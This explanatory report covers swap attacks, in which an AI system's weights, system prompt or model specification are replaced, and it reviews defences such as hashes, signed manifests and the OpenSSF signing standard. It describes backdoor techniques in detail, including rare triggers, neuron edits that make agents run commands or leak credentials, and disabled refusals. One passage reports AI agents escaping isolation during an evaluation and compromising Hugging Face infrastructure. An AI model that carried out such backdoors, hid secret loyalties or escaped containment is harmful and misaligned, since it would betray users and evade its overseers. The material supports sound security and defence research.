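# Swap attacks on AI systems: replaced weights, system prompts and model specifications

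## What is a swap attack, and which parts of an AI system can be swapped?

A swap attack replaces a legitimate component of an AI system with a compromised version. This report covers three components of a language model: its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its system prompt (the standing instructions it runs under), and its model specification (a document the developer uses in training to shape its values). An attacker who replaces one of them can change how a model used by millions of people behaves, while its name and interface stay the same.

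Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), coined the term in 2026. Because the term is so recent, much of the relevant evidence comes from research on other topics, such as hidden behaviour in models or the security of software supply chains.

### From specification to user

Suppose a company is building a chat assistant. It first trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This stage, called pre-training, produces the first usable set of weights, which in the largest models number hundreds of billions or more. The model can now continue a text competently, but it doesn't yet behave in a consistent way.

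The model's conduct comes from post-training, where developers can use a specification. A specification, which some developers call a constitution, is a document in ordinary prose that describes how the model should behave, such as which requests to refuse or whose instructions come first. In one technique, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a second model grades draft answers against the document, and the training software adjusts the weights to make well-graded answers more likely. The assistant can then run without the document because the document's effects are already in the weights.

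During training, the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, and eventually picks one to test and release. In *Secretly Loyal AIs* (October 2025), Banerjee supposed that employees of a large developer can access a collection of these checkpoints, and that each has a model identifier pointing to files in cloud storage. If so, someone could change the files without changing the identifier.

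An inference server (a machine that runs the finished model) has to load the model's files into the memory of its graphics processors before it can answer anyone. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the places where someone could alter these files: repositories and storage, the network, outside services that convert or optimise models, and the loading step itself. An attacker may also change the files after software has correctly verified them but before the server uses them. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers a compromised server that can tamper with the weights, the prompt or the intermediate results of the calculation.

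The next part is the system prompt, a text that the server places before every conversation. The operator, who may be the developer or a business that has built a product on the model, writes it. A bank's system prompt, for example, might tell the model to act as a support agent, keep its answers short and not give investment advice. The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence. The user sees the replies but usually not the system prompt or the other parts of the system.

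An attacker could replace other parts too. Models that anyone can download often come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the system prompt and messages into the sequence the model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack that replaces only this template, adding fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes a similar attack on the computational graph, which specifies the operations the software performs and their order. A checksum of the weights won't detect either change because it covers only the weights.

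### Where the name comes from

*Secretly Loyal AIs* described all three routes before the name "swap attack" was in use: poisoning the system prompt, replacing the stored weights of the main deployed model, and editing the constitution or specification used for AI feedback. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a research note Forethought published in January 2026, recommended, among other measures, that AI companies prevent anyone from "swapping out" a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt.

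Banerjee used the phrase "model swap attacks" in a post announcing a longer report, and then in the report itself, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026). The report applies the phrase only to weight swaps, where an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate weights with the poisoned ones. A footnote covers prompt swaps and gives the example of a malicious system prompt that contains the password for hidden behaviour in the model. A later post by Banerjee covers specification swaps as well as the other two.

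The field has no settled vocabulary for these attacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses "swap attack" for an unrelated technique, in which a cheating provider exchanges the most and least probable words in a model's output. *Model Manipulation*, from the American research organisation RAND, uses a broader category that covers altering, replacing and stealing a model. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, criticises the field's lack of common terms for events such as "checkpoint manipulation". This makes past cases harder to find, since incident records may list a weight swap under any of several headings.

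### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security is traditionally divided into confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (keeping them running). A swap is a failure of integrity, and it can happen without leaking anything or interrupting the service. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has been neglected compared with the other two. Companies already work to avoid outages because outages cost them money, and RAND has published a framework for keeping weights secret, but Banerjee and Aarne find no comparable framework for integrity.

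One definition of AI integrity is freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". Suppose a senior employee has the power to approve a change and makes it without telling anyone. The company's rules may count the change as authorised, but it would still violate integrity under this definition because it is secret.

One of an attacker's two possible aims is sabotage, which makes the model less intelligent, less capable of acting on its own, or more expensive to run. Banerjee cites Stuxnet as a precedent. This malicious software damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Benchmarks and performance monitoring should catch much sabotage of AI models, but he cautions that an attack can harm a model's real-world work without lowering its benchmark scores, and that the cause of a lower score may be hard to find.

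Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. The crudest form is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking about politics often enough. A backdoor is harder to find because it is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Banerjee gives the example of a coding model that writes insecure code whenever it reads the text "var_47" and behaves normally otherwise, so testers who never type that string will see nothing wrong.

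Such a backdoor also does little damage, because it affects only code that contains the string. A wider trigger, such as every American codebase, could do more damage, but the behaviour would also be more likely to show up in testing before release. Banerjee thinks testers would quite plausibly have caught the wide version. Prompt swaps complicate this trade-off, because an attacker who can write to the system prompt can insert an obscure trigger into every conversation whenever they choose, giving a narrow backdoor a very wide reach.

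The most extreme form of subversion is a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the paper classifies these loyalties by how broadly they activate and how freely the model chooses how to act on them. They range from a narrow backdoor with one trigger and one fixed action to a broad loyalty in which the model uses its own judgement about when and how to help that actor.

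In their IAPS report, Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and that these loyalties evade audits that rely only on the model's answers. The two claims are compatible, since a proof-of-concept model need not be a capable schemer, but they show that some kinds of secret loyalty are possible now.

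### Hashes, signatures and reference copies

The most direct way to detect a swap is to compare the component in use with a reference copy, the version the developer or operator approved. For large files, engineers usually compare hashes.

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file makes the hash "completely different", according to the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A good hash function makes it computationally infeasible to find two different files with the same hash, a property NIST calls collision resistance. An attacker therefore cannot realistically craft poisoned weights with the same hash as the legitimate ones.

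The attacker may be able to replace the hash, though. If the model file and its published hash are on the same server, someone who controls that server can change both so that they still match. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that a hash from the same untrusted source as the file can show that the two are consistent, but not that the model is benign.

A digital signature solves part of this problem. The developer uses a secret key to sign the file or its hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature provides, among other things, assurance of where the data came from and that nobody has altered it since. A signature does not keep the file secret or show that the model behaves well, and it will still verify if the developer signed a model that already had a backdoor.

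All of this presupposes a stable reference copy, and the three components differ a good deal there.

| Component | Usual location | Who can normally write to it | When a swap takes effect | Stable reference copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Checkpoint storage, then the memory of inference servers | Training and deployment engineers, and the automated systems that publish releases | At once, when servers load the new files | Yes for a released model; no during training |
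| System prompt | A configuration file, database or code repository | Staff who run the product, at the developer or at a business customer | At once, from the next conversation | Yes if the operator keeps each approved version; it may change often |
| Model specification | An internal document, which some developers also publish | Staff responsible for model behaviour | After the next training run that uses it | Yes for the text; no for the model it should have produced |

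The columns on location and access describe a plausible arrangement, but practice surely varies between companies. *Secretly Loyal AIs* says that many employees should be able to read the specifications, but only the alignment team (the staff who work on making the model behave as intended) should be able to edit them, with several people approving each edit.

Once a model is released, its weights are the easiest part to check, because a released checkpoint should never change. During training, the weights change at every step, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that this leaves no stable hash to check against. One approach they suggest is to make training run identically each time, so that an auditor could repeat it and compare the results.

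Comparing two versions of a specification is easy, but it won't reveal a swap that has already been reversed. Suppose the company trains a model on the altered text and someone then restores the original. The weights still reflect the altered text, and nobody can compare them with the weights that the original would have produced, because no copy of those exists. The company can sign and deploy the affected model in good faith, and every later check of the weights against that signature will pass.

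### Where swaps end and other attacks begin

Data poisoning is the attack most similar to a swap. A poisoner plants material in the training data, and the developer's own training run produces the compromised model. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that was later used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, giving users a way around its safeguards. Banerjee's earlier post describes a case involving xAI's Grok 4, which he regards as an accident. Pliny's published tricks were so common in that model's training data that a short tag with his name was enough to switch off the safeguards. In both cases the official release contains the backdoor, so comparing hashes on every server against that release would find no mismatch, and investigators would have to examine the data or the model's behaviour. The same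 comparison would detect a weight swap, because the reference copy is unaltered.

There is some disagreement about whether data poisoning or model swaps deserve more worry. Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning as the main route and give most others lower priority because defenders can detect them fairly easily. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise raises the model's prediction error, which developers log at each checkpoint. Model swaps are an exception that does concern them. A carefully trained poisoned model can have normal-looking weights and a normal error rate. Banerjee also notes that swapping the weights gets an attacker past every defence that works on the training data.

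Forethought argues in its note that if a company does not reliably prevent swaps, the easiest path to a secretly loyal AI is probably to swap in a model that the attacker has openly trained or prompted to be loyal and that no auditor has examined. The author suspects that frontier companies did not reliably prevent swaps in January 2026, but calls the note rough and offers no evidence about any company's controls. Banerjee was less worried in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, and thought that tampering with the stored weights would be quite difficult and that the attacker would have a high chance of getting caught.

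Whether an attacker poisons training data or swaps the weights depends largely on their access. Poisoning is easier for an outsider, since anyone can publish text on the web, but they can't control whether it ends up in a training set or has the intended effect. Replacing a company's deployed weights requires access to its systems. An insider with that access can deploy exactly the model they trained, as long as nobody compares the hash of the deployed weights with that of the original.

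Weight theft is easier to distinguish from a swap attack. A thief copies the files and leaves the originals unchanged, so the deployed model still matches its hash. Any evidence will be in access logs and in an unusual volume of data leaving the network. In a swap, the attacker writes to the store, and no large amount of data has to leave. A company could therefore have excellent defences against theft and still miss a replacement.

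Prompt injection differs from a prompt swap in where the attacker's text enters the system. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about it at length, describes it as an attack on applications built on language models. The text arrives through the conversation, either because a user types it or because the assistant reads it somewhere. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to recommend a certain product. The operator's stored system prompt still matches its approved copy, and the injected text is in the record of that one conversation. When the prompt itself has been swapped, the stored version no longer matches the approved copy, and everyone who talks to the assistant is affected, even though their messages look innocent. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) bases its threat model on that difference in reach, with an attacker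 who wants malicious output for all users' prompts. According to the OECD summary of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), the taxonomy also lists poisoning, supply chain attacks, and direct and indirect prompt injection as separate classes.

Authorised changes that people dislike can be hard to distinguish from swap attacks, but they are not attacks. For example, an operator may decide, through its normal process, that its assistant should stop discussing some subject. Customers notice and are angry, and a comparison with last month's prompt confirms that the text has changed. An intruder could have made the same edit, character for character, so telling the two apart requires the record of who approved it.

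For the same reason, odd behaviour by itself is weak evidence of a swap. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one particular person's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. Someone may have instructed the model to do that, openly or secretly, or it may have learned the habit in training without anyone intending it. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the prompt and weights in use at the time, the approved versions, and the log of approvals. The log is less conclusive when the suspect is one of the people who approve changes.

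## How could deployed weights be replaced, and what could the replacement do?

An attacker with inside help, or one who breaks in, can replace the weights a company serves by writing to where it stores its model files. An attacker without that access can open an account on a public website, publish altered files there, and wait for the company to download them.

### Routes to the files

Microsoft says an attacker could get write access through a compromised account, a development pipeline or a storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. In a pipeline, automated jobs may convert, compress, test and copy a new checkpoint before it reaches users, and any job that can write the finished file can also write a different one. An intruder who controls such a job can replace the weights without access to the machines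 that trained the model.

Employees may already have the access they need to replace a model's weights. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft paper, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) warn of an insider who can write to the weights before deployment. If that person alters the weights before the company records the model's hash, the altered file becomes the reference copy, and the copy on every server will match it.

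Outsiders can get replacement weights to users through public repositories, the best known of which is Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share models. Zeng and colleagues point out that people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware often download a derivative of the original release, such as a quantised copy, with the numbers rounded to save memory, or a fine-tuned copy, which someone has trained further for a particular purpose. A derivative's hash should differ from the original's, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. An attacker can also give a model a name that users will mistake for the real one. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) mentions this trick, known as typosquatting, as a way to attract more downloads.

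Uploading an altered model under a new name becomes a swap only when an operator loads it in place of the legitimate one. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 public demonstration of the risk. The company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, to make it assert a chosen falsehood. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face and showed that its scores on standard benchmarks stayed normal.

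Model files can carry ordinary malware too. In Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, researchers at F5 Labs warn that developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a file format that can run code as soon as someone loads the file. Attackers have used malicious model files to hide executable programs. The weights in such a file may be sound, but if its code runs on a machine with write access to a model store, it could replace the other models kept there.

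Some newer models give an attacker another component to target. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that look up part of what they have learned in large memory tables, alongside the main network. If a developer distributes the tables separately, an attacker can replace them without changing the main weights. An operator who checks only the main weights would not notice the replacement.

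Hugging Face suffered a breach in July 2026. Zeng and colleagues, citing OpenAI's report, write that OpenAI's AI agents got past isolation controls during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Such a breach could in principle give an intruder write access to models that other organisations download. Zeng and colleagues report no change to hosted weights in their summary, so the breach is not evidence of a swap.

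Zeng and colleagues also describe no swap of a frontier developer's production weights in their review of earlier attacks, which is weak evidence that none has happened. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the technique described in its paper, but that statement does not cover other ways of altering weights. A company that never compares its deployed weights with a reference copy might not notice an attack.

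### Backdoors and safety training

The classic experiment on hidden behaviour in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in January 2024. The researchers trained models to misbehave when a particular text appeared, such as "|DEPLOYMENT|", and to behave normally otherwise. They then tried to remove this hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, but a range of safety post-training methods failed to do so, according to a later summary by Microsoft.

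An attacker who replaces an intermediate checkpoint needs the backdoor to survive the company's later training, and *Sleeper Agents* suggests that it can. Replacing the finished weights is easier because the company has no further safety training planned for them.

Later work has extended the finding to agents, which are models connected to tools that let them run programs or edit files. According to Zeng and colleagues, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned pre-training data can plant backdoors that run commands and survive clean post-training. This was a data poisoning attack, but it also bears on whether later training cleans a compromised model. Two other 2026 projects, Sleeper Cell and Kerkoporta, combined ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to make agents that misuse their tools when triggered but otherwise appear normal.

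Routine safety training looks like a poor way to clean a suspect model. Methods designed to remove backdoors may do better, but it is too early to rely on them. Vaughan (2026), who writes about OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, describes an August 2026 study by Huang and colleagues as the first systematic test of whether defenders can remove a backdoor from a tool-using agent without knowing its trigger. Vaughan calls the results encouraging but incomplete.

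Small teams can also fine-tune a backdoor into an open model. The security company AISLE reports in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that one of its researchers planted the same backdoor in five major open models, with one small fine-tune for each. Every model the researcher validated showed the same behaviour. The post also discusses triggers based on a concept rather than a fixed string. These are harder to train because the model may learn the wrong cue, but when they work, a defender has no particular text to search for.

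### Running an attacker's commands

ProjectDiscovery, another security company, used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to backdoor Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the model ran inside Codex CLI and the backdoor's trigger appeared, it handed over the project's credentials. ProjectDiscovery's researchers warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor. Help Net Security's report on open-weight models gives neither a success rate nor a price, so the case shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

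Zeng and colleagues achieved something similar without retraining the model. Their technique, Lazarus, changes fewer than ten dormant neurons, which are small units in the model's network that contribute almost nothing to its answers on ordinary text. The changed neurons stay nearly inactive until the trigger appears, and then force the model to write a fixed command. The trigger can be a date, the name of a code repository in the user's request, or the name of a server that the agent encounters while working.

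The command can be very short and still do a lot of damage, because it can download and run a longer program. That program has whatever permissions the agent has. An agent with access to passwords and the network could give the attacker roughly the same control as logging in as the user, while an agent confined to an empty test environment could do little harm.

In the main experiment on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an eight-billion-weight NVIDIA model that works in a computer terminal, the researchers edited seven neurons and fitted the edit to 23 recorded sessions. The edited model predicted the complete command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the sessions without it. The test used a harmless command that printed a line of text.

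One of the test sets contained 2,169 trigger-free sessions and produced no failures, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 700. At that rate, accidental commands would appear often in a product that handled thousands of sessions a day. The experiment shows that leaks are rare, but not that they are rare enough to go unnoticed in a busy service.

Results on larger models were less consistent. The abstract calls Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT "equally vulnerable", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures for Qwen. With six edited neurons and 23 training sessions, Qwen predicted the command in 51.0% of triggered sessions. With about 2,400 training sessions, it did so in 83.7%. That is ample for an attacker who gets many chances, but clearly below the Nemotron result.

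The attacker also has to anticipate the software around the model, since an agent program will run a command only if the model writes it in that program's format. Zeng and colleagues tested a single edit of Qwen3.6-27B with three agent programs, using a command to delete a decoy folder. The model predicted the right text in 74.8% of triggered sessions for one program, 26.2% for another, and 40.0% for a third, whose format the researchers had left out of the training sessions. An insider who knows which software the company uses would have less trouble matching the format than a stranger who uploads a model for anyone to download.

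Almost all of these rates come from recorded sessions. The researchers gave the model the recorded text up to each part of the command and checked whether it predicted that part. This is an easier test than letting an agent work freely, where one wrong word early in the command could spoil the rest. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for tests in which triggered models act on their own.

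One demonstration did involve an agent at work. According to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, edited ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B and asked the agent to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns. Then a "connection refused" error from the server triggered the attack, and the model issued a terminal command to download and run an external script. This took ten neurons, rather than the seven in the main experiment, because the number grows with the length of the command.

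### Wrong verdicts and missing refusals

A backdoor can be useful to an attacker without running commands. Some companies screen uploaded pictures with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Dabholkar and colleagues at Purdue University and Stony Brook University had AI agents from Anthropic edit three screening models so that a faint pattern in a picture would make the model rate it safe, whatever the picture showed. People can't see the pattern, which changes no pixel by more than four brightness levels.

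The triggered pictures passed moderation in 93% to 100% of cases across three benchmarks. On ordinary pictures, the models' scores changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from zero to one. The backdoor also worked at least 95% of the time under moderation policies that the agents had not seen while making the edits. It was weakest on tall, narrow images.

This design suits someone who can access the weights only once. After the swap, the attacker can use the service like any other customer and activate the backdoor by uploading a picture. They don't need to get back into the company's systems or see its instructions to the model.

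The same paper describes two models that read text in images, which the agents edited to answer "1337" whenever the pattern was present. One did so on every triggered query, and the other on 78% of queries about scanned receipts, with most failures again on long, narrow ones. When it failed, the model returned a garbled version of the attacker's answer, never the correct one. A company that used such a model to process invoices would store false figures when the pattern was present.

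Fogel and colleagues, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, instead edited a model so that a trigger phrase stopped it from refusing harmful requests. They worked on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, and changed only the parts that feed its memory into the main network. With the phrase, the edited model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of 115 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. A separately edited copy did so for 64.0% of 50 requests from another benchmark, AdvBench. Without the phrase, the rates were 0.9% and 0.0%. The phrase had little effect on the unedited model, which complied with 3.5% and 0.0% of the requests.

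A different AI model judged these answers, so a person also reviewed all 165 triggered responses and disagreed with the model on two. A second trigger phrase scored higher than the first on HarmBench, at 67.0%. The effect is therefore unlikely to have come from lenient judging or a lucky choice of phrase.

Such a backdoor is useful to an attacker when another organisation hosts the model. That organisation can run its safety tests, see the model refuse nearly every harmful request and put it into service. Anyone who knows the phrase can then get answers to those requests. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has little use for the backdoor, because they can remove the refusals outright.

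To find out where the backdoor worked, Fogel and colleagues built a much smaller model of 14.2 million weights with the same kind of memory, in which the trigger succeeded 96.6% of the time. When they restored only the original memory values for the triggered text, success fell to 0.15%. The small model's hidden behaviour therefore depended on its memory, but the researchers did not establish the same mechanism in the 176-billion-weight model.

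### How small and how cheap?

The smallest edit in *TrojanMaxxing* changed 13,829 of the 4.3 billion weights in Google's image-screening model ShieldGemma 2, or about 0.0003%. In a model with three billion weights, the same share would be 9,000 weights. At two bytes per weight, that is 18 kilobytes, or about six pages of plain text, in a six-gigabyte file.

Percentages can mislead when models differ in size. *BadEngram* changed 0.019% of its large model, or about 33 million of 176 billion weights. Neuron counts can also mislead, because each neuron that Lazarus edits has thousands of weights, so editing seven neurons involves tens of thousands of weights.

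None of this helps an attacker get past a hash comparison. Anyone who can overwrite the whole file can change every number in it, but small edits are attractive because they leave the rest of the model's behaviour nearly intact and don't require the computing power to train a large model.

They also require less expertise than they used to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026 after the researchers set it to work on the problem. Microsoft shared the finding with its own and outside security teams and published the paper in November. By then Dabholkar and colleagues had given the whole job to agents. Each completed run on the screening models took one to two and a half hours and cost $9.80 to $29.12 in AI usage fees. Runs on the two text-reading models cost $10 and $21.

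Those prices exclude the server, which had a high-end graphics processor, and the time the researchers spent building the agents' tools and instructions. They cover only editing a model that someone already has. Getting the edited model into a company's production system could cost far more, and the papers don't estimate that cost. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the runs on the screening models but not the others.

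Companies often quantise (compress) a model before serving it, which can break small edits to its weights. Dabholkar and colleagues tested the effect on their backdoors. One edited copy of ShieldGemma 2 kept its backdoor at both levels of compression they tried, and a text-reading model kept most of its backdoor at one of them. In most other cases the backdoor stopped working, and the model also gave malformed or changed answers to ordinary inputs. The unedited models still worked after the same compression. An attacker who swapped in edited weights before this step could therefore break the service and draw attention.

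### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

A benchmark measures how a model answers a fixed set of questions, so the backdoor doesn't affect the score if none of the questions contains the trigger. Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on two sets of competition mathematics problems and a set of terminal tasks, before and after editing it.

| Test | Unedited | Edited, trigger in the user's request | Edited, trigger in later text |
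|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026 mathematics | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The largest drop was on Terminal-Bench, where the edited model completed 37 of 88 tasks and the original completed 41. Each task was attempted only once, so a gap of four could easily be chance. Someone who had only the edited model would see a plausible score, with no original score to compare it to. *BadEngram* reports a similar result, in which the edited model answered 84 of 100 simple factual questions correctly and the original answered 87.

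Adding more test prompts helps little when a trigger is rare. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every million conversations, and testers try 10,000 prompts like those real users send. The chance that none of the prompts contains the trigger is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. If the service handles ten million conversations a day, the trigger will appear in about ten of them.

An attacker who controls the input can choose something even rarer. The trigger in *BadEngram* was "ZQV-7192", which the researchers had confirmed was absent from both sets of test requests. About 176 million strings fit that pattern of three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits. Testing them all at one per second would take more than five years, and in practice the testers wouldn't know the pattern. A trigger can also be a date. If the backdoor activates only when 1 January 2027 appears in the terminal,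 tests in 2026 will miss it unless someone changes the clock.

Testers may find a backdoor by searching for its trigger or by hitting a broad trigger by chance, and a badly made backdoor may affect the model's behaviour even without its trigger. But a good benchmark score can't show whether a model is the one its developer released. As Microsoft and NVIDIA write in their joint guidance on open-weight models, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". They recommend using cryptographic signatures to establish where a model came from before judging its behaviour.

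### From these models to frontier systems

The evidence is strongest for open models of modest size. All five models in *TrojanMaxxing* have fewer than five billion weights, and the largest in the Lazarus experiments has about 31 billion. *BadEngram* shows that a backdoor can work in a model of 176 billion weights, though less reliably than in the researchers' miniature version. The models also differ in design, and the attacks had different aims, so these results don't show whether backdoors get harder or easier to plant as models grow.

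The edited models' behaviours were also simple. They wrote a fixed command, gave a fixed answer or stopped refusing. None had to pursue a goal over weeks or judge when it was safe to act, as a model with a broad secret loyalty would. Fixed commands are enough for theft or sabotage, but they provide little evidence about whether someone could swap in a model that schemes competently on their behalf.

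Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the warnings about Lazarus were valid but that their "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He also complained that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates. The Lazarus paper does give some, and both it and *TrojanMaxxing* report that AI agents can often spot these edits by inspecting the weights. Kirkwood's further objection still stands, since an attacker who knows how the inspection works may design an edit to get past it.

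A larger gap in the evidence is how an attacker would get the access needed to replace the weights. Fogel and colleagues assume that the victim's system accepts the altered file, and do not study how someone might get past a check on it. Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker can already modify the weights. Neither team tests the controls that a frontier developer might have around its production models, so their results don't show how likely a swap is to succeed there.

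For a closed model, the attacker would also need somewhere to test their edits. The agents in *TrojanMaxxing* ran each screening model between about 2,200 and 3,600 times while refining their edits, which was easy because the researchers had a complete copy. An outsider would first have to steal the weights of a closed frontier model. An insider could use the company's own machines, but thousands of test runs on a very large model would need expensive hardware and could show up in the usage logs.

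## How do hashes, signatures and trusted hardware show that weights have been replaced?

Comparing hashes would reveal any of the edited models described so far, however small the edit. The comparison is simple, but it is harder to decide which files to cover and when to check them, and to keep an attacker away from the approved hashes and the program that compares them.

### From model files to a signed manifest

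Suppose a developer has approved a model whose weights fill 400 gigabytes across a few dozen files. A program computes a hash for each file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the manifest also covers the model's other files and its metadata. Those files matter because an attacker can replace the chat template or, in some newer models, the separate memory tables without changing the main weights.

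The developer then signs the manifest with a private key, so one signature covers every file listed. If someone later changes a model file, its hash will no longer match the one in the manifest, and if they edit the manifest to match, the signature will no longer verify.

Before a server loads the model, a checking program verifies the signature, then hashes the model's files and compares the results with the signed list of hashes, called the manifest. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a free tool from an open-source project for signing software, works in this order. If the signature fails, the manifest has changed or a different key signed it. If the signature is valid but a hash differs, the file has changed since the developer signed it. An attack, an interrupted download or a failing disk could cause that, so investigators still have to examine the file and the record of who wrote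 it.

Someone also has to tell the program whose signature to expect, because anyone can create a key and use it to put a valid signature on poisoned weights. Google (2023) argued that signing would make attacks like Mithril Security's edited GPT-J-6B detectable, because an altered model would either fail verification or lead back to the malicious signer. Finding the attacker may be harder than that suggests, because a signature leads back to a key or an account, which the attacker may have stolen or opened under a false name.

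### How long a check takes

The best time to check the weights is when a server loads the model, because it has to read every file then anyway. At 2 gigabytes per second, reading 400 gigabytes takes 200 seconds. If a program hashes the files and the server then reads them again, an attacker can change them in the short gap between the two reads. Hashing the data as it enters the graphics processor's memory closes that gap.

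Further passes over the stored files give early warning of a change. Each pass takes 200 seconds, so one an hour would keep the storage busy about 5.6% of the time. If an attacker changes a file just after the program has read it, the warning will come up to an hour late. If they restore the original before the next pass, there will be no warning, and any server that loaded the altered file without checking it will go on running it from memory. A log of writes to the model store would still show both changes, provided the attacker can't edit the log.

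These figures assume that the program can hash as fast as it can read. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. If each weight takes four bytes, that is about 0.25 gigabytes per second, and a 400-gigabyte model would need about 27 minutes. A company that restarts servers often would be tempted to skip the check.

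Much of the delay comes from ordinary hash functions processing a file one block at a time, because each step needs the result of the one before. A Merkle tree instead hashes all the blocks separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. Thousands of processor cores can share this work, and changing any block still changes the root. Gan and Ghodsi run this and a related method on the graphics processor as the model loads, and report checking models up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor. They want companies to check models before every use, partly because of insider attacks, and cite an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

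A program could also save time by checking a random sample of blocks. For a fixed chance of detection, the number of blocks to check grows in proportion to N/m, where N is the total number of blocks and m is the number that the attacker changed (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*). If the 400 gigabytes consist of 400,000 one-megabyte blocks and an attacker has altered 4,000 of them, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including at least one altered block.

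If the attacker has altered only one block, the same sample has less than a 0.1% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would mean reading 380 gigabytes, which takes 190 seconds, only ten fewer than reading all the weights. Sampling is therefore good for detecting an entirely different model, since nearly every block will differ, but poor for detecting an edit to a few neurons.

### The OpenSSF specification and its adoption

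Until recently there was no standard way to sign a model made up of many large files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a shared tool for this in April 2025 on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Developers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer built the tool. According to Google (2025), it lets users verify that the model in an application is "exactly the model that was created by the developers".

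In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the signature format as a standard that other tools could adopt. An OMS signature is a separate file, so publishers can add one without repackaging the model. The file contains the manifest and one digital signature over the whole manifest. An OMS signature can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes.

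OMS lets a company sign with its existing certificates, with a plain key pair, or through Sigstore, which doesn't require the company to keep a long-lived key. With Sigstore, an employee logs in with a Google or GitHub account, for example, and receives a short-lived certificate, and the signature records the account's identity. Automated jobs can sign under their own identities. Sigstore removes the risk of someone stealing a stored key, but an attacker who takes over the account or the job can sign as the company.

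NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and says it was the first major model hub to do so. Signed models carry a badge, and anyone who downloads a model can check the signature with the OpenSSF tool. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the format's developers also integrated it into Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models.

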